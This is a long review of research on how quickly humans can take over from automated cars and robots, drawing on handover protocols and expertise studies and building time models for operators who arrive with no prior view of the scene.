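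*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator experiments aimed at making takeover requests adapt to the driver and the road. In one, 29 people had 7 s to avoid a hazard, and the warning appeared either in their line of sight or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. In the other, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 s before the car stopped driving itself.

The position of the warning mattered for some people. The researchers used eye movements to sort the 29 participants into two groups. The 14 who spent more time looking at the road took 2.75 s to respond wherever the warning appeared. The 15 who were more absorbed in their task took 2.45 s when the warning was in their line of sight and 2.81 s when it was on the tablet. They also missed 14 requests, 12 of which appeared on the tablet. The groups overlapped a good deal, so a car could easily misclassify a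 driver.

Gomaa and colleagues use results like these to propose rules for an adaptive system, but they tested only fixed settings. One rule gives drivers a longer time budget and a line-of-sight warning for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings. Another gives them a shorter time budget and a lower display for hazards in simple surroundings. The second rule has weak support because the experiment that varied the time budget contained no hazards. The two experiments also defined "complex" differently, as fast country roads in one and busy city streets in the other.

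### Telling the operator that nothing is wrong

A remote operator may also need to know when a stopped car doesn't need help. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people watch three, five, seven or nine simulated automated cars and call another operator if one got stuck. Each car's video had a timer showing how long the car had been stationary and a message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". The video's border turned amber after 10 s, which meant the stop was probably temporary.

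When the researchers left out the amber alert for the last event in each trial, people called for help more often, both when the car needed it and when it didn't. The researchers had expected them to miss cars that needed help. The alert had apparently reassured people that the car had detected that it was stopped, which reduced unnecessary calls but also some necessary ones.

The missing alert may also have looked like a fault. Participants had learned that a green border meant the car was moving, so if the border stayed green while the timer kept counting, they had good reason to think something was wrong. The result is therefore clearer evidence about contradictory displays than about displays that simply give no alert.

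The written messages had a stronger effect than the colour. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car requested it and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. They were also more likely to step in the longer a car had been stationary. More than half of the unnecessary calls were for cars picking up or dropping off passengers, and some participants asked for updates on the passengers.

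Bogg and Birrell suggest that a car should confirm when all is well and send no message when it is unsure. Silence could make operators look more closely, but they could not tell an unsure car from one that has lost its connection. An explicit message such as "unsure why I have stopped" seems safer.

### How people brief each other

Hospital doctors face a similar problem at shift changes, when they take over patients whose recent history they have not seen. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested a standard handover called I-PASS at nine children's teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. The outgoing doctor first says how ill the patient is, then summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

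| Measure | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Spoken handover per patient | 2.4 min | 2.5 min |

Errors fell by 23%, and handovers took about as long as before. The study covered 10,740 admissions, but it compared each hospital with its own earlier results, so other changes could have contributed. The hospitals also trained their staff and gave them feedback, so the trial is good evidence for the whole programme but can't show how much of the benefit came from the order of the briefing.

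Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for position relief, an incoming air traffic controller first studies the displays and listens to the radio while a colleague is still in charge. She then receives a spoken briefing and states that she has taken responsibility, and the outgoing controller checks that nothing has been left out. This order prevents the kind of confusion about responsibility that arose in the Asiana cockpit. It also gives the incoming controller time to study the traffic before she becomes responsible for it.

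In *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover* (2019), Clark, Stanton and Revell applied this kind of handover to driving. They studied how two drivers talk when one passes control to the other, as a guide to how a car might do it. Speech leaves the driver's eyes free, which could help because most drivers on the Gothenburg test track looked at the instruments before the road.

Speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, a 17-word message would use up a 7-second time budget and leave the driver no time to act. Even "Stopped car ahead, left lane clear" takes 2.4 s to say, and a car at 28 m/s travels 67 m in that time. A longer exchange, with questions and a repeat of the main points, suits a planned motorway exit or a vehicle that has already stopped.

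### A ten-second briefing for a stalled robot

The following briefing is an invented example. A household robot has stopped in a bedroom, and a remote operator hears the briefing while watching the robot's live video.

| Item | Words |
|---|---|
| Goal | "Taking a mug to the kitchen." |
| Last action | "Turned left." |
| What failed | "Left wheel stopped turning." |
| What it is holding or touching | "Right hand holds full mug." |
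| What is moving nearby | "Dog behind." |
| Options | "Wait, reverse or call resident." |

The 24 words take 9.6 s at 150 words a minute. The goal comes first because, according to the theory Pew borrows, it gives the operator a framework for the other facts. The options come last because the operator can't judge them without those facts. For example, reversing would seem sensible to an operator who didn't know about the mug and the dog.

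The briefing should give anything urgent before the goal, just as I-PASS puts the severity of the illness first. If the robot's arm were pressing against a person, the operator would need to hear that immediately. He should also confirm what he is about to do before the robot moves. He needs to know exactly when he has control, and the robot's software needs to register it.

A display can convey some facts better than a spoken briefing. A coloured outline can mark the jammed wheel, and a force display can show how firmly the hand is gripping the mug. The dog's position needs a live marker, because the dog may have moved by the time the operator hears "behind".

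### Replay or live view

The briefing doesn't include the reason the wheel stopped. A replay of the last ten seconds might show the lamp's cable sliding under the wheel as the robot turned, even if the cable is now hidden in the live picture. The captain of Air France 447 lacked this kind of history when he returned to the cockpit.

Replay also takes time. Ten seconds of video played at double speed lasts five seconds, and in that time a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 7 m and could cross the room. An operator who watches only the replay may act on a scene that has changed, or mistake the recording for the live picture. Showing the replay and the live picture together avoids this but divides the operator's attention, and people in Mutzenich's experiment scored worse when they had a second camera view.

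The live view should therefore come first if anything nearby is moving or the robot might fall. Once the operator knows the robot can safely wait, a short replay is probably worth the delay, especially if the cause of the problem is not visible. The transparency and takeover experiments did not compare live views with replays, so this order is an inference. A replay won't help if the camera was facing the wrong way or if the problem was a force, which video doesn't show.

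### When the briefing is wrong

The robot's software writes the briefing, and it may have caused the stop by misinterpreting the scene. If the briefing gives a cable as the cause when the motor has failed, the operator may take longer to understand the problem than he would with no explanation.

Having the operator repeat the briefing back catches words he misheard, but it doesn't catch a false statement that he heard correctly. Reporting measurements before interpretations is safer. "Left wheel stopped turning" can come straight from a sensor, while "caught on a cable" is a conclusion. The display could label it as one and show the picture it is based on. "Right hand holds full mug" may also be a conclusion, if the software has only assumed that the mug is still there.

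Operators could also look at the live picture before hearing the briefing, as air traffic controllers do. Even three seconds would let the operator notice that the robot's hand is empty before he hears otherwise in the briefing. This delays the briefing, so it makes sense only when the robot is stable.

A system can instead ask one narrow question, as the Waymo car did at the school bus in Austin. That takes less time than a full briefing, but it gives the operator little chance to correct a mistake the question does not cover. If the robot asks whether the floor behind it is clear, the operator may answer correctly and never learn that its wheel is jammed.

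Designers could test briefings much as Mercado's team tested plans, by making three in every eight wrong. They would need to record how often operators noticed the errors as well as how soon they acted, because a false briefing worded confidently could make operators act sooner.

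## Experience and training: how much faster do skilled operators understand a scene?

An operator can learn from a briefing that a robot's left wheel has stopped turning. One who has freed dozens of stuck robots may know at once what that usually means, while a newcomer has to work it out. The best measurements of this difference come from studies of chess players, fire commanders and radiologists rather than drivers or robot operators.

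### Stored patterns

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) let three players look at a chessboard for 5 s and then rebuild the position from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong club player eight and a beginner four. Masters in earlier experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had done better, placing 23 or 24 pieces out of 25, but some of Chase and Simon's positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, which their master said he found difficult. With nine new positions that avoided this, the three players placed 81%, 49% and 33% of the pieces correctly, which agrees closely with de Groot's results. The study tested only one player at each level, which is a very small sample.

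The master probably had no better memory in general. People can hold only a few items in short-term memory, but for a master each item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces, which psychologists call a chunk. Chase and Simon first estimated that experts know about 50,000 chunks.

Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, measured how much time these patterns save. Twenty players saw positions for between 1 and 60 s, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

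P = 100 − B × e^(−c(t − 1))

P is the percentage of pieces placed correctly and t is the viewing time in seconds. After viewing the board for one second, a player places 100 − B per cent of the pieces correctly, and c describes how quickly the remaining percentage is gained with more viewing time. The table uses their curves, and the third column is calculated from them. "Expert" is the chess rank below master, and class A is the rank below expert.

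| Player | Correct after 1 s | Viewing time needed to match a master's first second | Correct after 1 s, pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 71% | 1 s | 19% |
| Expert | 34% | 12 s | 15% |
| Class A | 25% | 30 s | 9% |

A chess master takes in as much in one second as a good amateur does in half a minute. Gobet and Simon reproduced the results with a computer model in which recognising patterns is quick and learning them is slow. Some of the patterns are templates, such as a well-known opening with about a dozen pieces in place and empty slots for the others. In the model, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, but learning a new pattern takes 8 s. A driver's knowledge of motorways might work similarly, with the lanes and barriers already in place and slots for the other cars.

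A chess player can remember a position without knowing what to do about it. But de Groot found that masters' advantage lies in thinking of good moves, and that they consider about as many moves as weaker players do.

Fire commanders seem to make decisions in much the same way. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently, and 78% of these decisions took under a minute. In 127 of the 156, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works, without comparing options. Klein's team called this recognition-primed decision making. If they are right, an expert who understands a familiar scene already knows what to do.

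The times are rough, because commanders estimated them from memory, in some cases years later, and the researchers counted "immediately" as less than a minute. They interviewed no novices for comparison. Most of the commanders had also been in charge since the start of the incident, so their decision times don't show how long someone new to the scene would need.

Radiologists look at pictures they have never seen before. In *Lung lesions* (Oestmann, Greene and colleagues, 1988), four observers looked at chest X-rays from 80 patients with lung cancer and 40 healthy people. The table shows how many cancers they detected when they raised false alarms for 20% of the healthy people.

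| Viewing time | Obvious cancers detected | Subtle cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 70% | 30% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 74% |

The result is impressive for obvious cancers but much less so for subtle ones, because someone who picked 20% of the X-rays at random would find 20% of the cancers. Detection became considerably worse once viewing times fell below 4 s. Lu and colleagues cited these figures when they planned their traffic videos, but judged that less than a second was probably too short for moving traffic, because people need several looks to search it.

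An expert's first impression of the same image can also change between viewings. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same breast X-rays on two occasions, seeing each for half a second. Only 13 were consistent enough across the two occasions to meet the usual minimum standard for reliability.

Extra time doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of experience. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, gave 23 untrained people a short slide presentation on how to judge breast X-rays. The participants did not do consistently better with unlimited time than with half a second, but the researchers had asked them to go by their first impression, so a careful search might have helped more. The size of the experts' advantage depends on the task. In *Exploring the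 effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists detected 64% of the nodules in a set of chest X-rays, and people without radiological training detected 49%.

### When the scene breaks the pattern

Strong chess players usually keep some of their advantage in recalling a board even when the pieces are shuffled at random. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments with such boards and found that the strongest players did better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, in which the master's advantage disappeared, a result textbooks have repeated ever since.

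Stronger players' remaining advantage on shuffled boards is small. Players rated 400 points higher remember about five more pieces from a real position, but only about one more from a shuffled board. That rating difference is roughly two-thirds of the gap between the masters and class A players in the timed experiment. The fitted curves also imply that a master would have to study a shuffled board for about a minute to remember as much as after one second with a real position.

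This matters for takeovers because automation tends to stop in unusual scenes, once its designers have dealt with the common ones. But a scene that is unusual for the software may be ordinary for a person. The car in the German Aerospace Center's experiment, for example, stopped at a puddle, a sight familiar to drivers. Real streets and bedrooms are also more orderly than a shuffled chessboard. Experience should therefore still help operators with many of the scenes that stop a machine, but least with those that are unfamiliar to them too.

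The fire commanders' worst case was of this second kind, a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. Commanders made only 6 of 22 decisions there in under a minute, compared with 116 of 134 at the other incidents. They were probably also slower because nobody was clearly in charge at first, several departments had to agree, and many of the decisions were less urgent.

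Experts may not realise when they need more time. In *Chest "gestalt" and detectability of lung lesions* (Oestmann, Greene and colleagues, 1993), three readers detected fewer cancers in rotated chest X-rays than in upright ones, even with unlimited viewing time. But they spent 4.4 s on a rotated X-ray and 4.0 s on an upright one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, compared 16 radiologists with 18 medical students. After 200 ms, the radiologists did better with upright X-rays than upside-down ones, while the students were guessing in both cases. Increasing the viewing time to 500 ms helped the radiologists only when the X-rays were upright.

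In a second experiment, Bilalić's team marked a spot in advance and asked whether the tissue there was a nodule. The radiologists still did better than the students, but turning the X-ray upside down no longer made a difference. A narrow question may therefore preserve some of an expert's advantage in an odd-looking scene, as long as it is the right question. When a robot has fallen on its side, its camera shows the room rotated by 90 degrees, and a simpler remedy may be to have software turn the picture upright before the operator sees it.

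A stored pattern can also help an expert notice that something is wrong. Klein's team describe a firefighter who led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the main fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water did not fit together.

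He made the right decision before he understood the scene. A remote operator could do the same by keeping a robot still when something about the room seems wrong. But experience can also mislead, since an operator who has freed fifty wheels from cables may expect a cable the next time a wheel is stuck.

### Drivers and remote drivers

Wright and colleagues found that experienced drivers gain situation awareness sooner than inexperienced ones. The viewing times from the traffic-video experiments do not come from expert drivers. Participants in the first experiment had held a licence for 5.4 years on average, and many drove less than once a week.

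More experienced drivers might have reconstructed the traffic layout sooner, but perhaps not by much. Lu and colleagues let the cars in their videos overtake on either side and warned participants that the traffic would not always follow the rules. This made it slightly less useful to know where fast cars usually are, just as knowing chess is less help in remembering a board when the pieces have been shuffled.

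Years of ordinary driving give people no practice at taking over from automation. In experiments, drivers take over about a second sooner the second time they do it, but that doesn't show whether they would still be faster months later or whether they understand the road sooner.

Hans and Adamy followed trainee remote drivers for longer, using data on safety-driver interventions during 25 trainees' first 800 km in Las Vegas. Interventions per 100 km fell steeply over the first 400 km, or about 19 hours of driving at the trainees' average speeds, and levelled off between 400 and 500 km. The largest improvement came within the first 200 km, especially in braking for signs and in reacting in time to obstacles and other road users.

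Most of the mistakes were mild. In 104 of the 183 cases, the car broke a minor rule or made someone else react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or would have done so if the safety driver had not stepped in. There was a significant chance of damage to the car in only two cases.

The learning curve is probably real, but it may look steeper than it was. The distance recorded between 500 and 800 km would cover that whole stretch for only about 16 people, so the later averages do not represent all 25 trainees equally. If the weaker trainees left early, the average would have improved even without any learning. Safety drivers may also have become more willing to wait before intervening as they grew to trust a trainee. Hans works for Vay, the company that developed the remote-driving system.

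Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean faster understanding. A trainee might see a stop sign immediately and still brake late, because distance and deceleration are hard to judge from a screen. In a survey of 19 of the company's remote drivers, 58% named braking as a challenge. One reported releasing the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary, which compensates for the equipment. Drivers with more than 3,000 km of experience said braking had become second nature.

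### The machine, the place and the type of failure

An operator taking over a stopped robot can draw on three kinds of knowledge. The first is about the machine, such as how wide it is, what its cameras miss and how it responds to the controls. The second is about the place, such as where the door is and which rug slides. The third is about the type of failure, such as what usually stops a wheel and how to tell a trapped cable from a dead motor.

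The evidence that training works is strongest for learning to operate the machine. The remote drivers' improvement in braking fits this, as do the faster second runs in the experiments with a click-to-guide car and with crate-lifting humanoids. But in those two experiments people also repeated the same task in the same surroundings, which may have made them faster.

Knowing the local roads probably saves operators a lot of time, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other training and experience. Vay teaches its trainees the system and the local streets, including where the network connection may be weak. Hans and Adamy cite earlier work suggesting that drivers who know the roads can concentrate on driving and anticipate dangerous places. They cannot tell from their own data how much each part of the course contributed to the improvement.

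According to Boston Engineering, highly trained teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge that simulated movements before carrying them out were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams without these advantages. But the teams knew the size and position of almost everything on the course in advance and had practised on it, so their operators had little left to work out during the event.

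One team's display kept showing a virtual valve wheel after the team had moved on to other tasks. This was only a minor distraction because the operators knew the course so well, but the observers warned that it could be a significant problem in an unfamiliar building. An operator who connects to a different home every few minutes has no such knowledge of the place, however well he knows the robot.

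The best evidence on the type of failure is Landman's small experiment with pilots, in which unpredictable practice helped with similar faults but not with an unrelated one. This fits the chess results, which suggest that people learn particular patterns that help only in situations they match. A training course for remote operators should therefore include many causes of a stop, including some that look alike on camera. It would also need refreshers, since operators may forget how to handle failures they rarely see.

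### Germany's technical supervisors

German law assigns the remote assistance of Level 4 vehicles to a "technical supervisor", who must have a suitable professional background, such as an engineering qualification. Everyone in the German Aerospace Center's experiment had such a qualification.

According to Schrank and colleagues, the supervisor's duties are to approve alternative manoeuvres, switch off the automated driving function when necessary, assess the signals the car sends about its condition and take any steps needed for safety. If the car has had to bring itself to a safe stop, the supervisor also contacts the passengers.

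An engineering background should help most with the car's signals, because reading them takes knowledge of the machine. It is less obviously useful for judging whether a cyclist is about to pull out. The experiment cannot show whether this background makes people faster, because every participant had it.

The law relies more on the car being able to wait safely than on supervisors being quick. This is sensible, because someone with an engineering qualification may still be slow to understand an unfamiliar street. Waymo tests its agents separately on each type of request, which checks more directly whether they can recognise the problems they will face.

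## Models of how the time grows when the operator arrives cold

An operator arrives cold if he has never seen the scene and does not know how it came about. Researchers have not isolated how many seconds this adds. But researchers who study people supervising several robots have divided the operator's time into stages, and psychologists have modelled how people resume interrupted work. Their models allow a rough estimate of the added time.

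### Interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, wanted to estimate how many robots one person can run at once. They divide the effort of dealing with a robot into four parts:

- choosing which robot to help
- regaining context, which means working out the robot's situation
- planning what the robot should do
- turning the plan into commands

Olsen and Goodrich think regaining context is probably the main limit on the number of robots one operator can control. An operator who looks through a front camera has to remember what is beside and behind the robot or search for it again, and one who arrives cold can only search. They also warn that regaining context may take longer if software picks the robot, because the operator doesn't know why that robot needs attention.

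They give no measured times. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, estimated the effort indirectly, from experiments in which people searched mazes with simulated robots:

IE = AT / FO

IE is interaction effort, AT is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, and FO is the average number of robots active at once. IE ranged from about 2.5 to 4.5. Olsen and Wood treat it as a score for comparing displays, not as a time in seconds. IE rose by 25 to 46% when a lower-resolution display forced people to scroll.

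In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) define interaction time as the time an operator needs to orient to the robot's situation, decide on a command and give it. Twelve people used two to eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. The average interaction was only 2.34 s shorter with eight robots than with two, so operators did not take longer to deal with each robot when they had more of them. But the robots shared one map, and a label showed what each robot needed, so the operators had little context to regain.

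### Waiting time

A machine may need help long before anyone starts to help it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add up two causes of this delay:

WT = WTQ + WTSA

WT is the total waiting time. WTQ is the time vehicles spend in a queue while the operator deals with another. WTSA is the time they wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't realised they need attention. Crandall and Cummings use the same measure. WTI is the time a vehicle waits while the operator works on its problem.

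Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones. The averages were 35.0 s for WTQ, 263.7 s for WTSA and 81.5 s for WTI. These appear to be totals for a 30-minute session in a simulation that ran several times faster than real time, so they should not be read as delays per request. The proportions are more useful, with lost awareness (WTSA) accounting for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. A robot that alerts the operator can avoid much of this wait, but only if its software detects that something is wrong.

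Cummings and Mitchell also name the quantity that matters most for a cold arrival, the time an operator needs to reorient to a vehicle's problem after turning to it. They could not measure this time because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone and when they sent it a command, but not when they understood the problem.

### Resumption lag

The resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action on the original task. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found that this lag grew with the length and difficulty of interruptions lasting up to a minute. This agrees with Altmann and Trafton's 2002 model, in which a goal fades from memory unless the person can rehearse it.

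Full recovery takes longer than the first action. In a computer game about deploying tanks, players needed about ten actions, or 15 s, to return to normal speed after an interruption of 30 to 45 s. A simple equation describes the pattern:

RT(p) = F × e^(−A), where A = a + a² + … + a^(p−1)

RT(p) is the player's time for action p after the interruption, and F is the time for the first action, when A is zero. The strength a measures how much recalling one part of the task helps the player recall the next. For practised players, F was 3.84 s and a was 0.504. The first three actions therefore take 3.8, 2.3 and 1.8 s, and later ones settle at about 1.4 s. The interruption adds about 4 s in total.

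An operator who arrives cold has no memory of the scene to recover, unlike a driver who looks up from her phone, so he has to build his understanding from the picture. Resumption lag, the time people take to resume an interrupted task, would be a poor guide to how long that takes and would probably underestimate it.

### The time as a sum

Fong, Kaber and colleagues, in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest splitting an operator's response time into delivering the request, noticing it, gaining awareness and planning, and carrying out the plan. A finer division separates finding out what is in the scene from finding out what went wrong:

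T = t_notice + t_connect + t_orient + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act

T is the time from the request to an informed action, so it can be much longer than a takeover time. Each term is the length of one stage, in seconds. Noticing ends when the operator turns to the request, and acting ends when the machine starts to carry out the command. The stages in between are the same as in the breakdown of a remote intervention that Wolf and Diermeyer got from their experts.

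Five features of a scene should make particular stages longer:

| Feature | Stage that grows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant objects | Orient | People who glanced at crowded traffic scenes missed more pedestrians and cyclists |
| Moving objects | Orient | Viewers of traffic videos knew the lanes after 3 s but were still improving on relative speeds at 20 s |
| Unfamiliar place or viewpoint | Orient | Rescue-robot operators most often failed to grasp what was around the robot |
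| Missing history | Diagnose | The captain of Air France 447 never identified the stall after he returned |
| Hidden physical state | Diagnose, act | Expert surgeons relying on video misjudged the position of a hidden clip a third of the time |

The evidence on motion is the strongest, because the experimenters varied the viewing time and measured what people gained from it. The evidence on missing history is the weakest, because it comes from one accident in which the warnings were also misleading. The rescue-robot and surgical studies show that people make mistakes in these conditions, but not how many extra seconds they would need to avoid them.

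### A levelling-off curve

As people look at a scene, their understanding grows quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The following curve illustrates this pattern. It was not fitted to takeover data, though Gobet and Simon fitted a curve of the same form to chess players' recall.

A(t) = M − (M − A₀) × e^(−t/τ)

A(t) is the share of the relevant facts that the operator knows after t seconds of viewing. A₀ is the share he knew at the start, and M is the largest share he could get from the available view. The time constant τ (tau) sets the pace: every τ seconds, the gap between what he knows and M shrinks by 63%. If he needs to know a share N before he can act safely, the viewing time is:

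t = τ × ln[(M − A₀) / (M − N)]

The table shows the result when he needs 90% of the facts.

| τ | Knows half at the start | Arrives cold | Arrives cold, and the camera can show only 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3.2 s | 4.6 s | 7.7 s |
| 5 s | 8.0 s | 11.5 s | 19.1 s |
| 10 s | 16.1 s | 23.0 s | 38.3 s |

Doubling τ doubles the predicted time, whereas knowing half the facts in advance cuts it by only 30%, because the last few facts take the longest to find. A driver's main advantage over a remote operator may therefore be a smaller τ, because she knows what motorways are like and can turn her head. Remembering particular cars may help her less.

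The last column shows the effect of a poor view. When the view hides 8% of the facts, the operator has to look for two-thirds longer, and if the camera shows 90% of them or less, he will never reach the required level by looking.

Realistic values of τ are hard to choose. If "levelled off" in the traffic-video experiment means reaching 95% of the final score, τ was about 1 s for lanes and 4 s for distances. No comparable figure exists for a cluttered room seen through a robot's camera. The curve also shows understanding building up smoothly, but the operator may diagnose the problem all at once, on spotting the cable.

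### Three worked cases

The table applies the sum to a driver who has to change lanes on a motorway, a remote assistant who helps a robotaxi stopped at a junction, and a remote operator who takes over a humanoid holding a load. The driver has been sitting in the car, while the other two arrive cold.

| Stage | Motorway car at 28 m/s | Stopped robotaxi | Humanoid with a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.7–4 s | 1–8 s | 1–8 s |
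| Connect | 0 s | 0.5–2 s | 0.5–5 s |
| Orient | 3–12 s | 3–12 s | 5–20 s |
| Diagnose | 0–2 s | 1–15 s | 5–30 s |
| Decide | 0.2–1 s | 1–8 s | 2–10 s |
| Act | 0.5–1 s | 1–9 s | 2–10 s |
| Total | 4–20 s | 8–54 s | 16–83 s |

The driver's times to notice and orient come from simulator and traffic-video experiments. The remote operators' longest time to notice comes from the German Aerospace Center's workplace. The robotaxi's longest time to act allows for the extra seconds people in Karlsruhe spent tapping out a path. The humanoid's diagnosis time is based on the 7 to 31 s that the fastest and slowest rescue robots spent in a dead end. The other figures are guesses.

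The motorway car travels between 123 and 560 m before the driver makes an informed lane change. If a stationary car blocks her lane and she only has to brake, she can skip most of the orienting, and the total time falls to about 2 s, close to the 2.06 s that BMW's drivers took to brake with a 5 s time budget. She could therefore need 2 s or 20 s, depending on what she has to know.

The upper total for the robotaxi is close to the 41 to 58 s that people at the German Aerospace Center took from request to finish. This doesn't confirm the model, because the guesses were made with those results in mind. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" would be at or below the bottom of the range, which is plausible for an agent who only has to answer a narrow question about the scene.

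The humanoid takes longest because its operator has to learn about both the room and the forces on the robot. A colleague who had been watching the robot through the same system could skip connecting and orienting, which would reduce the range to 10 to 58 s. They might also have seen the cause of the problem, which would shorten the diagnosis. On these figures, arriving cold adds at least 5.5 to 25 s.

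Whether that matters depends on how long the robot can hold still. Suppose its motors can support the load for 60 s before they overheat. At the slow end of the range, the robot would drop the load 23 s before the operator was ready. Putting the load down before calling for help would be safer, if the robot's software can determine that it is safe to do so.

### Where the sum could be wrong

The stages can overlap. A driver's hands move to the wheel while her eyes search the road, and an operator may work out why a robot has stopped while he is still looking round the room. Adding up the stage times then overestimates the total, though the sum can also be too low if the operator settles on the wrong diagnosis and has to start again. The fixed order of stages is also a simplification, as Mutzenich's viewers showed.

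Each total also adds up either the fastest times for all the stages or the slowest, so most takeovers would fall somewhere in between. But a difficult scene can slow several stages at once, which makes times near the slow end more likely than if the stages varied independently.

A more serious weakness is that the values come from different people doing different tasks, such as rebuilding motorway traffic from memory and driving a rescue robot out of a dead end. Most experimenters have timed either one stage or the whole task, so there is little evidence that the stages add up as the formula implies.

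Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of operators the same stopped robot. One group would have watched it for the previous minute, and the other would be seeing it for the first time. The researchers could stop some trials early to ask what was near the robot and why it had stopped. The difference between the groups' times would measure the extra time needed when arriving cold, and the answers would show which stage it came from.

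### A robot-learning paper that leaves out the time to understand

*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a pavement robot that a person can guide by typing an instruction, drawing a path or setting a speed and direction, instead of steering with a joystick. To estimate how much human effort this saves, the researchers ran the system on recorded video while software judged when a person would have needed to step in. In one set of results, takeover is instantaneous and each full takeover lasts a single control step of 0.2 s. In the others, the person stays in control for 1, 2 or 3 s. None of the results includes time for the person to understand the scene first.

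The main result is that typed instructions reduced the time in human control by 44% compared with full takeovers lasting 2 s. But they also increased the number of interventions. The last column below adds a hypothetical 5 s to each intervention for understanding the scene.

| How the person helps | Share of time in control | Interventions per second | Share of time with 5 s added |
|---|---|---|---|
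| Full takeover | 22.4% | 0.116 | 80% |
| Typed instruction | 12.5% | 0.170 | 98% |
| Speed and direction | 9.1% | 0.152 | 85% |
| Drawn path | 7.7% | 0.150 | 83% |

When the person needs an extra 5 s to understand the scene at each intervention, full takeover uses the least of their time. Typed instructions use less time than full takeover only if understanding takes less than 1.8 s per intervention, and drawn paths only if it takes less than 4.3 s.

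This calculation is too pessimistic for a person who watches the robot continuously, because they would not have to understand the scene from scratch each time. The interventions are also only six to nine seconds apart because Ma and colleagues chose 29 difficult scenes. Leaving out the time to understand the scene may be a reasonable approximation for a constant watcher, but it is not for an agent who joins from a pool, as Waymo's do.

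Ma and colleagues also tested the robot on 2.8 km of real pavements, where a person controlled it for 1.73% of the time, compared with 9.7 to 16.9% for three other systems. The 1.73% doesn't include the time that person spent watching, which kept them from arriving cold.
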